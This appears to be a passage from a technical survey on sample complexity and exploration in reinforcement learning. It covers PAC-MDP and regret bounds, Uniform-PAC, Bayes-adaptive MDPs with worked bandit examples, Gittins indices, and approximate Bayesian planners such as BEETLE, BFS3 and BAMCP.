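Strehl and colleagues build an MDP out of many separate bandit problems. The agent is in one of N states, chooses one of A actions, collects a reward and then passes through one of two dummy states to a random one of the N states. In each of the N states, one safe action always pays 0.5 + ε. The other actions pay 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, except that some states have one action that pays 1 with probability 0.5 + 2ε. The agent has to find out in each state whether such an action exists, and nothing it learns in one state helps it in another.

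This takes many tries because a slightly biased coin looks much like a fair one. With ε = 0.01, the agent must tell a payout rate of 0.50 from one of 0.52. After n tries the observed rate is typically off by about 0.5/√n, so even after 2,500 tries the typical error is 0.01, half the difference between the rates. Halving ε quadruples the number of tries needed.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis had already proved in 2004 that finding a near-optimal machine in a bandit problem with A machines takes on the order of (A/ε²) · ln(1/δ) tries in the worst case. Strehl and colleagues apply this result to a learning agent. If an agent could guarantee at most m wrong choices in some state, then the action it took most often in 2m + 1 choices there would have to be the right one. The agent would have solved the bandit problem, so m cannot be smaller than the bandit result allows. The logarithm contains S because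 the agent must succeed in all N states with a total failure probability of δ, which leaves about δ/N for each.

The proof covers only algorithms that choose actions deterministically and change their policy only in the state they have just visited. It does not cover R-MAX, which recomputes its values in all states at once. Strehl and colleagues expected the result to hold without these restrictions. They also left the effective horizon out of the bound to keep the analysis simple.

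### Bringing the upper bound down

The R-MAX bound grows with S², but the bound for Delayed Q-learning grows only with S. *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2010) showed that an algorithm can estimate all S²A transition probabilities, as R-MAX does, and still avoid the S² growth. The proof for R-MAX requires each estimated next-state distribution to be accurate for every value function that the agent might combine it with. The paper's algorithm, MoRmax, needs accuracy only for the value functions that come up during the run. It keeps collecting fresh batches of m samples for each state-action pair and considers a new estimate only if the pair's value has dropped noticeably since the last estimate. This limits the number of updates, so m grows only logarithmically with S. The bound is SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶), or 6.4 × 10¹⁰ steps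 in the example, one-fiftieth of the R-MAX bound.

Such figures leave out constants, which can be enormous. With δ = 0.05 and m set by the formula in the MoRmax pseudocode, the agent must try each state-action pair in this five-state MDP about 5 × 10¹¹ times before it learns anything about that pair.

Lattimore and Hutter's *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* reduced the bound's dependence on the horizon from the sixth power to the third. Part of the improvement comes from taking variance into account. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step in a state where it stays with probability p, and otherwise falls into a state that gives no reward for a very long time. If p is above γ, an error in the estimate of p changes the estimated value by roughly 1/(1−γ)² times as much. For an accuracy of 0.1 with γ = 0.95, the estimate of p must be within 0.00025 of the truth. Ignoring logarithmic factors,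 Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the variance, requires about 16 million visits to the state. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance p(1−p), which is below 0.05 here, and requires fewer than 800,000. If p is lower, the variance is larger, but the agent leaves the state sooner, so an error in p has less effect on the estimated value.

Bounding the variance over a whole run also helps. The discounted total over the effective horizon cannot exceed the variance of the return, which is at most about 1/(1−γ)². Assuming the largest possible variance at every step would give a looser bound of 1/(1−γ)³.

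The algorithm, a version of UCRL (Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning), also drops R-MAX's requirement of m tries for every pair. The number of samples it needs for a pair depends on how often its current policy would visit that pair, since errors about rarely visited pairs can do little damage. This removes most of the 4,000 steps per try that the R-MAX proof allowed for hard-to-reach pairs.

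The resulting bound is SA/(ε²(1−γ)³), which gives 8 × 10⁶ steps in the example. At one step per second, this is about three months, compared with 100,000 years for R-MAX. But the proof assumes that each action has at most two possible next states and that the agent knows which ones. Lattimore and Hutter thought this assumption was probably unnecessary, but without it they could prove only a bound with an extra factor of S. In the journal version, *Near-optimal PAC bounds for discounted MDPs* (2014), the bound grows with the number of non-zero transition probabilities instead.

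Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reached the order SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) without restricting the next states, but only for very small ε. The threshold is one divided by an unspecified polynomial in S, A and the effective horizon, so it shrinks as the problem grows. They also proved a bound for every ε, in which the effective horizon is raised to the power 5.5. Ma and Lee then reduced that power to 3 for all finite discounted MDPs, with an added term that matters only for large ε. In the five-state example, their bound matches the best possible order for any ε up to 4. In both papers, each step is evaluated as if learning stopped there.

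| Upper bound | Order | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szita and Szepesvári | SA/(ε²(1−γ)⁶) | None | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Zhang, Zhou and Ji | SA/(ε²(1−γ)^5.5) | None | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Lattimore and Hutter | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³) | None | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Lattimore and Hutter | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | At most two next states | 8 × 10⁶ |
| Ma and Lee | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1−γ)²) | None | 8.2 × 10⁶ |

### Why the horizon appears cubed

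Lattimore and Hutter proved that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) poor steps in every MDP, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Their proof does not need the two restrictions that Strehl and colleagues used for their lower bound.

The MDP has a decision state from which every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except one that leads to the good state slightly more often. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, the bad state gives 0, and the agent stays in either for a long time. Each decision therefore affects a total reward of about 1/(1−γ), so an advantage of only ε(1−γ) in probability adds about ε to the expected return. The agent needs about 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) tries to detect that advantage.

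The remaining factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from a waiting state, where the agent spends about 1/(1−γ) steps before each decision and its actions make no difference. But under Kakade's definition, whether a step is poor depends on the agent's expected future reward. If the agent is going to choose wrongly at the decision state, its value is already too low while it waits, so every waiting step is a poor step. With γ = 0.95, a single wrong choice can count about twenty times.

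### Severity and timing

Szita and Szepesvári mention an alternative that avoids this multiple counting by looking only at the chosen action. It counts a step only if that action would lose more than ε in value even if the agent behaved optimally afterwards. This count is never higher than Kakade's, and it is zero in the waiting state.

Neither method measures how much the agent loses. In the example, a step on which the agent's value is 0.11 below the optimum counts as much as one on which it is 19 below. An agent that chooses medical treatments could have the same sample complexity whether it causes a thousand headaches or a thousand cases of organ failure. An action that permanently ruins the agent's prospects may count as only one poor step, because the criterion afterwards compares the agent with the best policy still available.

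Poor steps can also come at any time, so a person supervising the agent can't infer from a long stretch of good behaviour that there will be no more of them.

### A fixed tolerance and growing regret

Another problem is that the designer fixes ε in advance, so an agent can stay slightly below the optimum forever without any step counting as poor. In *Unifying PAC and Regret*, Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) point out that many PAC algorithms behave this way, because they stop learning once they have a policy within ε of optimal.

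Regret takes these small losses into account. It is easiest to define in the episodic setting, where the environment returns the agent to a starting state after every H steps. If πₖ is the agent's policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σ [ V∗(s₁) − V^πₖ(s₁) ]

where the sum runs over all K episodes and s₁ is the starting state of each. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode shrinks to zero.

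Suppose each episode is one play of a slot machine, and the agent can choose between machines that pay 0.50 and 0.55 on average. With ε = 0.1, an agent that always plays the worse machine makes no mistakes under the PAC criterion, because it loses only 0.05 per episode. Its regret after K episodes is 0.05K, which is 50,000 after a million episodes. Algorithms designed to minimize regret can keep it to about √(2K) in this problem, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 1,400 after a million episodes. But 0.05K is smaller than √(2K) for the first 800 episodes, so the fixed tolerance does harm only in longer runs.

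A designer who knows the length of the run can choose ε to suit it. If up to 1/ε² episodes are poor and each adds at most 1 to the regret, while every other episode adds at most ε, the best ε for a million episodes is about 0.01, which limits the regret to around 20,000. In general, this limit grows as K^(2/3), where K is the number of episodes. Dann and colleagues prove that a PAC bound of order 1/ε² cannot guarantee anything better, while good regret-minimizing algorithms achieve regret of order √K.

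Low regret doesn't imply few poor steps either. An agent could follow the worst possible policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the optimal policy in all others. It would fail a thousand times in the first million episodes. Its regret after K episodes would be only of order √K, but it would never stop failing. Dann and colleagues note that an algorithm with an optimal regret bound could still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment.

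They also prove that no algorithm can combine a finite PAC bound at a small enough ε with sublinear expected regret in all two-armed bandits. Suppose one machine pays with probability 0.5 + ε and a second pays with probability 0.5. To satisfy the PAC bound, the agent must, with high probability, stop playing the second machine after some finite number of tries. But if the second machine instead pays with probability 0.5 + 2ε, its early results may look just as bad by chance. The agent then abandons the better machine for good and loses ε in every later episode. This happens in only a small fraction of runs, but that is enough to make expected regret grow linearly. To avoid this, an agent has to return to every machine infinitely often.

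### Uniform-PAC

Dann and colleagues proposed a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which removes ε from the algorithm's inputs. With probability at least 1−δ, the number of episodes in which the policy's expected return is more than ε below optimal must be at most a polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and ln(1/δ), simultaneously for every ε > 0. The same agent must satisfy all these bounds in a single run, whereas ordinary PAC allows a different agent for each ε.

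Uniform-PAC implies the ordinary PAC guarantee at every ε, and also that the agent's policy converges to the optimal one with probability at least 1−δ. It also bounds regret. If, for every ε, at most C/ε² episodes fall short of the optimal return by more than ε, then the k-th largest shortfall is at most √(C/k), because otherwise too many episodes would exceed that level. Adding up the shortfalls over K episodes gives at most about 2√(CK), so regret grows no faster than √K. This bound holds with probability at least 1−δ, but expected regret may still grow linearly because of the remaining runs, as in the bandit argument.

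Existing regret algorithms failed this test because of their exploration bonuses. Many of them used a bonus of about √(ln K/n) for an action tried n times in K episodes. If the agent stops taking an action, ln K keeps growing, and the bonus eventually becomes large enough that the agent tries the action again. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses a bonus of about √(ln ln n/n), which depends on n but not K, so it doesn't grow while the action goes untried. In tests on randomly generated MDPs with 5, 50 and 200 states, UBEV learned much faster than a version of the regret algorithm UCBVI that differed from it mainly in this bonus.

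Uniform-PAC removes the need to fix a tolerance in advance and partly accounts for how large the losses are. If the bound is proportional to 1/ε², it allows only a hundredth as many losses above 10ε as above ε. But Uniform-PAC still doesn't limit when the losses occur, and Dann and colleagues define it only for episodic problems.

### The best bounds as of 2026

Researchers have almost settled how much regret is unavoidable in episodes of fixed length. With S states, A actions, K episodes of H steps, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, every algorithm has regret of order at least min{√(SAH³K), HK} in some MDP. In *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave an algorithm whose regret matches this lower bound up to logarithmic factors for every number of episodes. Their setting allows transition probabilities to differ between the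 steps of an episode, so the agent may have to learn H transition tables instead of one.

Earlier algorithms reached the optimal order only after a long burn-in. With five states, two actions and H = 20, the burn-in is about two million episodes in the analysis of UCBVI and about 5,000 in the best result before that of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, whose algorithm needs none. Even so, the lower bound implies that in the worst case any algorithm may lose a constant fraction of the largest possible reward over the first 200 episodes (SAH).

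They also show that the agent can output a policy within ε of optimal after about SAH³/ε² episodes. This is a PAC bound in Valiant's sense, so it does not count poor episodes along the way. Even a simulator that can sample any state-action pair on demand would not reduce the order of this number. In the worst case, then, the agent needs the episodes mainly to estimate what actions do, and having to travel to the right states adds little. For discounted MDPs, *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) shows that computing an ε-optimal policy takes on the order of SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) · ln(SA/δ) samples. This bound has the same polynomial part as the best bounds on poor steps, but it counts samples.

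Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, removed the last logarithms from the expected regret in the episodic setting, though only for a large enough number of episodes. Their algorithm drops the strict optimism that the PAC-MDP proofs for E3's successors rely on. Its bonuses shrink as the agent gains experience, and its estimates may fall below the true values. The proof limits how far they can fall and how much regret this adds.

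According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the episodic setting in which transition probabilities can change within an episode is still the only standard one where an algorithm is known to achieve optimal regret without a burn-in. If the probabilities stay the same throughout an episode and each episode's rewards total at most 1, the leading term of the regret can be as low as √(SAK), regardless of the episode's length. But the proof in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) adds a term of order S⁸A³, which is about three million for five states and two actions.

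In a continuing environment, with no episodes or resets, regret is harder to define. If it compares the agent's reward with the best long-run average, a single early action may lead to a region from which the agent can never catch up. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, explain that sublinear bounds on this regret therefore need extra assumptions, for example that the agent can get from any state to any other. The alternative is γ-regret, which adds up (1−γ)V∗(sₜ) − rₜ over the states the agent actually visits. Like Kakade's count, it compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state, so it needs no such assumption. The lowest achievable γ-regret after T steps is of order √(SAT/(1−γ)).

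Zamir, Zurek and Chen achieve the optimal order for both kinds of regret with one algorithm, and they greatly shorten the burn-in for average reward. The only earlier method that was optimal and computationally practical needed at least S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, or about 10³⁴ for five states and two actions. Their algorithm needs on the order of S³A steps, or 250 in the same example, if the choice of starting state changes the total reward by at most about 1. Their bounds are also somewhat less pessimistic than worst-case bounds, because they shrink when the environment has little randomness. In a deterministic MDP, the regret stays nearly constant however long the run.

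### Guarantees that outlast the agent

A bound on the number of poor steps can have the best possible order and still be too large to be useful. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, argues that PAC-MDP algorithms often explore too much and earn little reward for a long time. In many problems, the agent may not get close to the optimal value within its lifetime. He adds that researchers who proposed such algorithms rarely tested them with parameter settings that satisfied the proofs. They usually tuned the parameters instead, which improved performance but meant the guarantee no longer applied.

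His own experiment shows the difficulty in an MDP with five states in a chain, γ = 0.95 and rewards of at most 1. The PAC-MDP algorithm MBIE performed reasonably only when he ignored its guarantee and set ε so large that the guarantee was meaningless. No value in this MDP can exceed 20, so every policy counts as near-optimal when ε is 20 or more.

Kawaguchi's relaxed criterion, PAC-RMDP(h), compares the agent with what it could still learn from a limited amount of data. The R stands for "reachable", and a model of the environment is reachable if the agent could arrive at it from its current estimates by observing h more outcomes of each state-action pair. The standard is the optimal value of the reachable model closest to the truth. After a polynomial number of steps, the agent must be within ε of that standard with high probability. The criterion also requires that some polynomial h, written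 h∗, is large enough to bring the standard within ε of V∗, which rules out learning methods that would never approach the truth. An algorithm that satisfies the criterion with h = h∗ is also PAC-MDP, and a smaller h gives a weaker guarantee.

His optimistic algorithm for finite MDPs plans as if the next h tries of every action would all lead to the best possible next state. After n real tries, these imagined outcomes have weight h/(n + h). With h = 8, the weight is one half after 8 tries and one percent after 792. The typical error of the estimates shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, so the agent stops deliberately exploring long before its model is accurate, though it keeps improving the model with what it observes while exploiting. PAC-MDP algorithms have to keep exploring until the error is small enough.

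Averaged over 1,000 runs of the chain experiment, this algorithm earned more reward per step than the PAC-MDP algorithms. However, the standard it has to meet depends on the agent's own data and on the designer's choice of h. If h is small, the agent can meet this standard while the value of its policy remains well below V∗.

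## How does a Bayes-optimal agent decide when to explore?

A Bayes-optimal agent's prior and horizon (or discount factor) determine every action it takes, including when it explores. Its designer therefore doesn't have to choose how much the agent should still expect to learn, as Kawaguchi's designer does. The agent treats its own knowledge as part of its situation, and when it plans, it considers how its actions will change that knowledge as well as which states they will lead to.

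*Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* (Duff and Barto, 1996) recounts that Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba proposed replacing the state with a "hyperstate" in 1959. A hyperstate pairs the physical state with an "information pattern", which summarises what the past has revealed about the transitions. The resulting problem is now called the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP), a name that comes from Duff's doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002).

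### Adding the belief to the state

In a finite MDP, the agent can store its belief as a table of counts. For each state-action pair it keeps one number, α(s, a, s′), for every possible next state s′. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible lists of next-state probabilities. The agent's own probability of moving to s′ is that state's share of the total:

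P(s′ | b, s, a) = α(s, a, s′) / α₀(s, a)

Here b is the belief and α₀(s, a) is the sum of the counts for the pair (s, a). The starting counts are the prior, and they act like transitions the agent has already seen. If an action can lead to three states and each count starts at 1, the agent gives each state a probability of 1/3. If it then sees the second state, the counts become 1, 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If each count had started at 10, the same observation would have raised the second state's probability only to 11/31, or about 0.35.

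Bayes' rule therefore amounts to adding 1 to a single count. Kolter and Ng point out that this update is deterministic: once the agent knows which state followed its action, it knows its new belief b′ for certain. The only random part of a step from (s, b) to (s′, b′) is the next state, and the agent can compute its probability from the counts. So the BAMDP is an ordinary MDP with known transition probabilities, even though the agent doesn't know the real environment. With H steps left, the optimal values satisfy Bellman's equation:

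V_H(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | b, s, a) · V_(H−1)(s′, b′) ]

The sum runs over next states, and V₀ is zero. In the discounted version, γ multiplies the sum. The equation assumes the agent knows the rewards, but this loses no generality, because a designer can represent an unknown reward as a move to one of several extra states whose rewards are known.

The agent explores only because b′ appears on the right-hand side. If b replaced it, this would be the Bellman equation of the mean MDP, and an agent that solved it would plan as if it would never learn anything more. Ma and Lee describe the mean MDP as a simple and effective substitute for full Bayesian planning, and many algorithms use it. Cozzolino, Gonzalez-Zubieta and Miller suggested the method in a 1965 MIT report. Duff and Barto quote their warning about its main weakness, which is that if a very good policy looks bad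 at first, the agent may never collect the information it needs to recognise it.

Because the equation includes b′, the agent needs no bonus for novelty and no schedule of random actions. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005) explain in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* that reducing uncertainty is valuable only for the future reward it makes possible. The goal can also be something other than a sum of rewards. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the agent maximises the probability that its whole run meets a formal requirement, such as reaching a target without ever entering a forbidden area.

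### Two arms and four pulls

A two-armed bandit is small enough to solve by hand. One arm always gives a reward of 0.6. The other gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent's prior over that probability is uniform between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes its expected total reward over a fixed number of pulls, without discounting.

The agent's belief about the unknown arm consists of two counts, one for successes and one for failures, which both start at 1. The arm's expected reward is the success count divided by the total, so it starts at 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if the first pull succeeds and falls to 1/3 if it fails. The first pull of the unknown arm therefore has an expected immediate reward 0.1 lower than the known arm's 0.6.

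With three pulls left, suppose the agent tries the unknown arm.

- If it pays, the counts are (2, 1) and two pulls remain. The agent pulls the arm again. If it pays a second time, the expected payment is 3/4 and the agent uses its last pull there. If it doesn't, the expected payment is back to 1/2 and the agent takes the sure 0.6. These two pulls are worth 2/3 × (1 + 0.75) + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367, compared with 1.2 from the known arm.
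- If it doesn't pay, the counts are (1, 2). Another try would be worth 1/3 × (1 + 0.6) + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.933 over the two remaining pulls, so the agent switches to the known arm and collects 1.2.

Each outcome of the first pull has probability 1/2, so trying the unknown arm is worth 1/2 × (1 + 1.367) + 1/2 × 1.2 = 1.783. Three pulls of the known arm are worth 1.800, so the agent doesn't try the unknown arm.

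With four pulls left, three remain after the first.

- If the unknown arm pays, the agent pulls it again. After a second success, the last two pulls are worth 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. After a failure, the counts are (2, 2), and the agent switches to the known arm for 1.2. The three pulls are worth 2/3 × (1 + 1.5) + 1/3 × 1.2 = 2.067.
- If it doesn't pay, another try would lead to 1/3 × (1 + 1.2) + 2/3 × 1.2 = 1.533. The known arm gives 1.8, so the agent drops the unknown arm after this single failure.

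Trying is now worth 1/2 × (1 + 2.067) + 1/2 × 1.8 = 2.433, and the known arm only 2.400. The agent explores.

The prior and the arms are the same in both cases, and the first pull lowers expected reward by 0.1. Only the later benefit differs. If the first pull fails, the agent plays the known arm, as it would have done anyway, so it gains nothing from what it learned. If the first pull succeeds, the agent can expect to beat the known arm by 0.167 over two further pulls, or by 0.267 over three. Since a success has probability 1/2, the expected gain from the information is 0.083 with three pulls left and 0.133 with four, and only the second exceeds the 0.1 loss.

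An agent that plans with the mean MDP would compare 0.5 with 0.6 and never try the unknown arm, even with a million pulls left. Other rules explore too much. Posterior sampling, which acts optimally for an MDP drawn at random from the belief, would choose the unknown arm with probability 0.4 on the very last pull, when the information has no use. Dearden and colleagues proposed adding to each action's estimated value the expected gain from learning that value exactly, which is an upper bound on what the agent can gain from the information in a single try. Knowing the unknown arm's value exactly after one pull would add an expected 0.08 to each later pull. With three pulls left, the bonus is therefore 0.16, almost twice the 0.083 the agent can expect to gain, and large enough to make it explore when it shouldn't.

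For any number of pulls, there is a break-even payment at which the known arm would be exactly as good as trying the unknown one:

| Pulls left | Value of trying the unknown arm | Value of the known arm | Break-even payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.133 | 1.200 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 1.783 | 1.800 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 2.433 | 2.400 | 0.616 |

### Gittins indices

The discounted, endless version of the break-even payment is the Gittins index. John Gittins and David Jones presented it in 1972 as a solution to the multi-armed bandit problem, which many statisticians had thought unsolvable. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, a set of lecture slides, defines it through a calibrating arm that pays a known amount λ on every pull. The index of an uncertain arm is the λ at which the agent doesn't care which of the two it plays first. An equivalent definition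 is

G = max over stopping rules τ of E[ discounted reward up to τ ] / E[ discounted time up to τ ]

An arm's Gittins index is the highest average rate of reward that an agent can get from the arm if it may quit at any time. Being able to quit raises the index above the arm's expected reward, because the agent can leave after bad results and stay after good ones.

Weber tabulates the index for γ = 0.9. An arm with a uniform prior has an index of 0.703, although its expected reward is 0.5. The index rises to 0.800 after one success and falls to 0.500 after one failure. If the alternative is a known arm with a reward of 0.6, the agent would therefore try the unknown arm and drop it if the first pull fails, as in the four-pull problem. After a success followed by a failure, the index is 0.635 and the agent keeps pulling the unknown arm. In the four-pull problem it dropped the arm at that point,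 with only two pulls left.

The index can also favour the option with the lower estimate. For example, one drug might have cured one patient out of three, and another five out of eleven. With a uniform prior for each drug, their estimated cure rates are 0.40 and 0.46, but the first drug has the slightly higher index (0.5163 against 0.5156). The agent gives the next patient the first drug because it has tested that drug less, and the drug might still turn out to be much better.

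Gittins proved that with any number of independent arms, always playing the one with the highest index maximises the expected discounted reward. Weber's proof imagines a gambler who pays a fee for every pull. An arm's index is the highest fee at which he could break even on that arm alone, if he could stop whenever he liked. Whenever the results become so poor that he would rather stop, the casino lowers the fee to the current index. No strategy can then make an expected profit, so the expected reward can't exceed the expected fees. Each arm's fee only ever falls, and early payments count most under discounting, so always playing the arm with the highest current fee maximises the total discounted fees. A gambler who does this also breaks even, because he never leaves an arm before its fee is due to fall. His expected reward therefore equals the largest possible expected total of fees, and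 no other strategy can earn more.

The theorem makes the problem tractable because the agent can compute each index without considering the other arms. If each of ten arms can be in 1,000 belief states, there are 10³⁰ combinations, but the agent needs only 10,000 indices.

*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) uses a different problem to show why looking one step ahead is not enough. An agent has a prize worth 10 and can open two boxes for 1 each, but it can keep only one prize. The first box contains a prize worth 14 with probability 1/2, the second a prize worth 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. If the agent could open only one box, it should choose the first, which adds 1 on average, while the second adds 0.6. But since it can open both, it should start with the second, for an expected total of 11.4 instead of 11.3. A box's index is the value of the prize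 in hand at which opening the box stops being worth the cost. The index is 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so opening the box with the higher index first gives the right order.

Such problems are exceptional, and Scully and Terenin report that the bandit researcher Tor Lattimore calls them the "miraculous case". The proof requires discounted rewards, and each arm must stay unchanged while the agent plays another. In an MDP with several states, an action also moves the agent, which changes what it can do and learn next. Duff and Barto tried to adapt the index to MDPs by treating each action in the current state as an arm, where one "pull" lasts until the agent returns to that state. The agent then takes the action with the highest index. This method gives some weight to information, but it is only an approximation because it assumes a fixed policy for the states the agent visits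 before returning.

### Why exact planning fails

The number of hyperstates that a planner must examine grows with the horizon, because every step can lead to new beliefs. Bellman had already named this obstacle the "problem of the expanding grid". The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* gives the number reachable after t steps as S^t, where S is the number of states, if every state can follow every other. The choice between actions increases it further. In an MDP with five states and two actions, each step has ten possible continuations, so there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps. A computer that examined a billion histories per second would need about 3,000 years to examine them all.

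Many of these histories lead to the same counts, since the order of the transitions doesn't matter, but merging them still leaves a very large number of cases. The five-state MDP has 50 transition counts, and there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ ways to distribute twenty observations among them and almost 10⁴⁰ ways to distribute a hundred. For a fixed MDP, the number of possible counts grows only polynomially with the horizon, but the exponent is S²A − 1, which is 49 here. The two-arm example was easy because a single unknown probability leaves only t + 1 possible beliefs after t pulls of the unknown arm.

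The difficulty is purely computational, because the agent can work out its Bayes-optimal action without more data. Asmuth and Littman (2012), in *Learning is planning*, describe this as unifying learning and planning, leaving only planning. Most practical methods approximate this planning problem by simplifying the value function or examining only some of the possible futures.

### Simplifying the value function

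BEETLE (Poupart et al., 2006) does most of its planning before the agent acts. It uses the fact that the expected return of any fixed plan is a polynomial in the unknown transition probabilities. In the two-arm example, let p be the unknown arm's probability of paying. With two pulls left, the plan "try the unknown arm and stay only if it pays" earns p(1 + p) + (1 − p) × 0.6. Averaging this over the uniform prior gives 1.133, as in the table. The Bayes-optimal value at any belief is the highest such average over all plans.

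The number of terms in these polynomials grows exponentially with the horizon. BEETLE therefore replaces each polynomial with a combination of a small, fixed set of functions, and it improves its values only at a sample of beliefs collected in advance from random interaction. Choosing an action then takes little computation, but the agent may do badly at beliefs unlike those in the sample. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, the method has worked in small simulated problems, and larger ones require the designer to reduce the number of unknown parameters, for example by assuming that several transitions have the same probability.

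### Searching part of the tree

The alternative is to plan from the current belief at every step, ignoring beliefs the agent can no longer reach. Sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng introduced in 1999, builds a tree of possible futures. For each action, it draws C random next states instead of listing all of them, and repeats this from each sampled state to depth d. The tree has about (AC)^d nodes. This number doesn't depend on the number of states, S, so the method can handle MDPs with very large or infinite state spaces, including the BAMDP. But with two actions and five samples per action, a depth of twenty requires 10²⁰ nodes. In practice, the agent has to use a short horizon, so it misses the value of information that increases reward only beyond that horizon.

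Wang and colleagues extend only the promising branches. At each node, their algorithm draws an MDP from the belief at that node, solves it and follows its best action. This allows a deeper search with the same number of nodes, but having to solve a whole MDP at each node has limited the method to small problems.

Asmuth and Littman's algorithm, BFS3, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of every node. It follows the action with the highest upper bound, then moves to the next state where the gap between the bounds matters most. Asmuth and Littman prove that, with high probability, BFS3 is near Bayes-optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps. The proof assumes that the underlying search algorithm could plan well in the true MDP with the available computing time. For a combination lock, planning well would take about A^d simulated runs. They call this assumption "theoretically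 dubious but practically reasonable", because many environments are nearly deterministic or give intermediate rewards that help direct the search.

The BAMCP algorithm, from *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, avoids most of the cost of updating beliefs. Before each real action, it repeats the following steps until its time runs out:

1. Draw one MDP from the agent's current belief.
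2. Simulate a run in that MDP. At each node, take the action with the highest Q + c√(ln N/n), where Q is the average return so far, N the number of visits to the node, n the number of times the search has tried the action there, and c a constant.
3. On reaching a new node, add it to the tree and finish the run with a simple default policy.
4. Update the averages along the path with the return from the run.

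The agent then takes the action with the highest Q. The square-root term only directs the simulated search, although it resembles an exploration bonus. The agent's exploration of the real environment comes from the value of information in the BAMDP.

The simulations produce the right beliefs inside the tree without applying Bayes' rule there. In the two-arm example, suppose BAMCP simulates the unknown arm 600 times, drawing a new success probability from the uniform prior each time. The first pull succeeds in about 300 of these runs. Arms with high probabilities succeed more often, so they are over-represented in those 300 runs, and the average probability among them is about 2/3, the same value Bayes' rule gives after one success. This works only if the simulated agent chooses its actions from the history alone, without using the probability drawn for the current run. Guez, Silver and Dayan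 prove that BAMCP's value estimates converge to within a small, adjustable error of the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows.

BAMCP also samples only those parts of an MDP that a simulation visits. In a maze with 264 states, this made it 35 times faster. It could even plan on an infinite grid, where sampling a complete MDP would be impossible.

Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with several earlier algorithms, using the best parameter setting for each that took at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step. On a task with nine states, BAMCP earned slightly more total reward than BFS3 (388 against 382). In the maze, BAMCP collected 965 and BFS3 only 241. All rewards in the maze are many steps away, so BFS3's upper bounds stay too high until it has searched the whole tree to that depth. BAMCP starts to favour a route as soon as one simulation succeeds on it.

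The convergence result doesn't specify how many simulations are enough. Guez and colleagues acknowledge that the search rule has no finite-time regret bound, and that it can favor worse policies for a long time when the best policy lies in a region where rewards are generally low. The search is also slow to distinguish between actions of nearly equal value, but a wrong choice then matters little. In one of their tests, with γ = 0.95, the better arm was worth 10.088 and the other 10.084.

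### When there is nothing left to learn

Once the agent knows which MDP it is in, it can follow that MDP's optimal policy and no longer needs to plan over beliefs. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, therefore measure how hard a BAMDP is by its information horizon I, the first time step by which the agent is certain to have identified the true MDP, whatever policy it has followed. They assume that the true MDP is one of a finite list of candidates, so a planner can solve every candidate in advance and plan over beliefs only up to step I. If a task lasts 1,000 steps and I is 10, this removes about 99 percent of the belief-space computation.

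This measure is very demanding because it covers every policy. In the earlier example with two slot machines, one pull of the right-hand machine reveals everything, but an agent that always plays left never finds out, so the information horizon is infinite. Arumugam and Singh suggest restricting the set of policies to get a more useful number. Their planner also needs I as an input, and they concede that a designer will seldom know it.

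Even a short information horizon can leave too many beliefs to plan over, so the planner also groups similar beliefs. If every belief lies within a distance δ of the one that represents its group, the resulting policy loses at most 4δ(H − 1)H² compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. For H = 20, guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires a δ of about 0.00003. With two candidate MDPs, that means roughly 15,000 groups, which is manageable, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of candidates. Coarser groups make planning faster, but the agent may treat a strong suspicion as certainty and settle on the wrong MDP.

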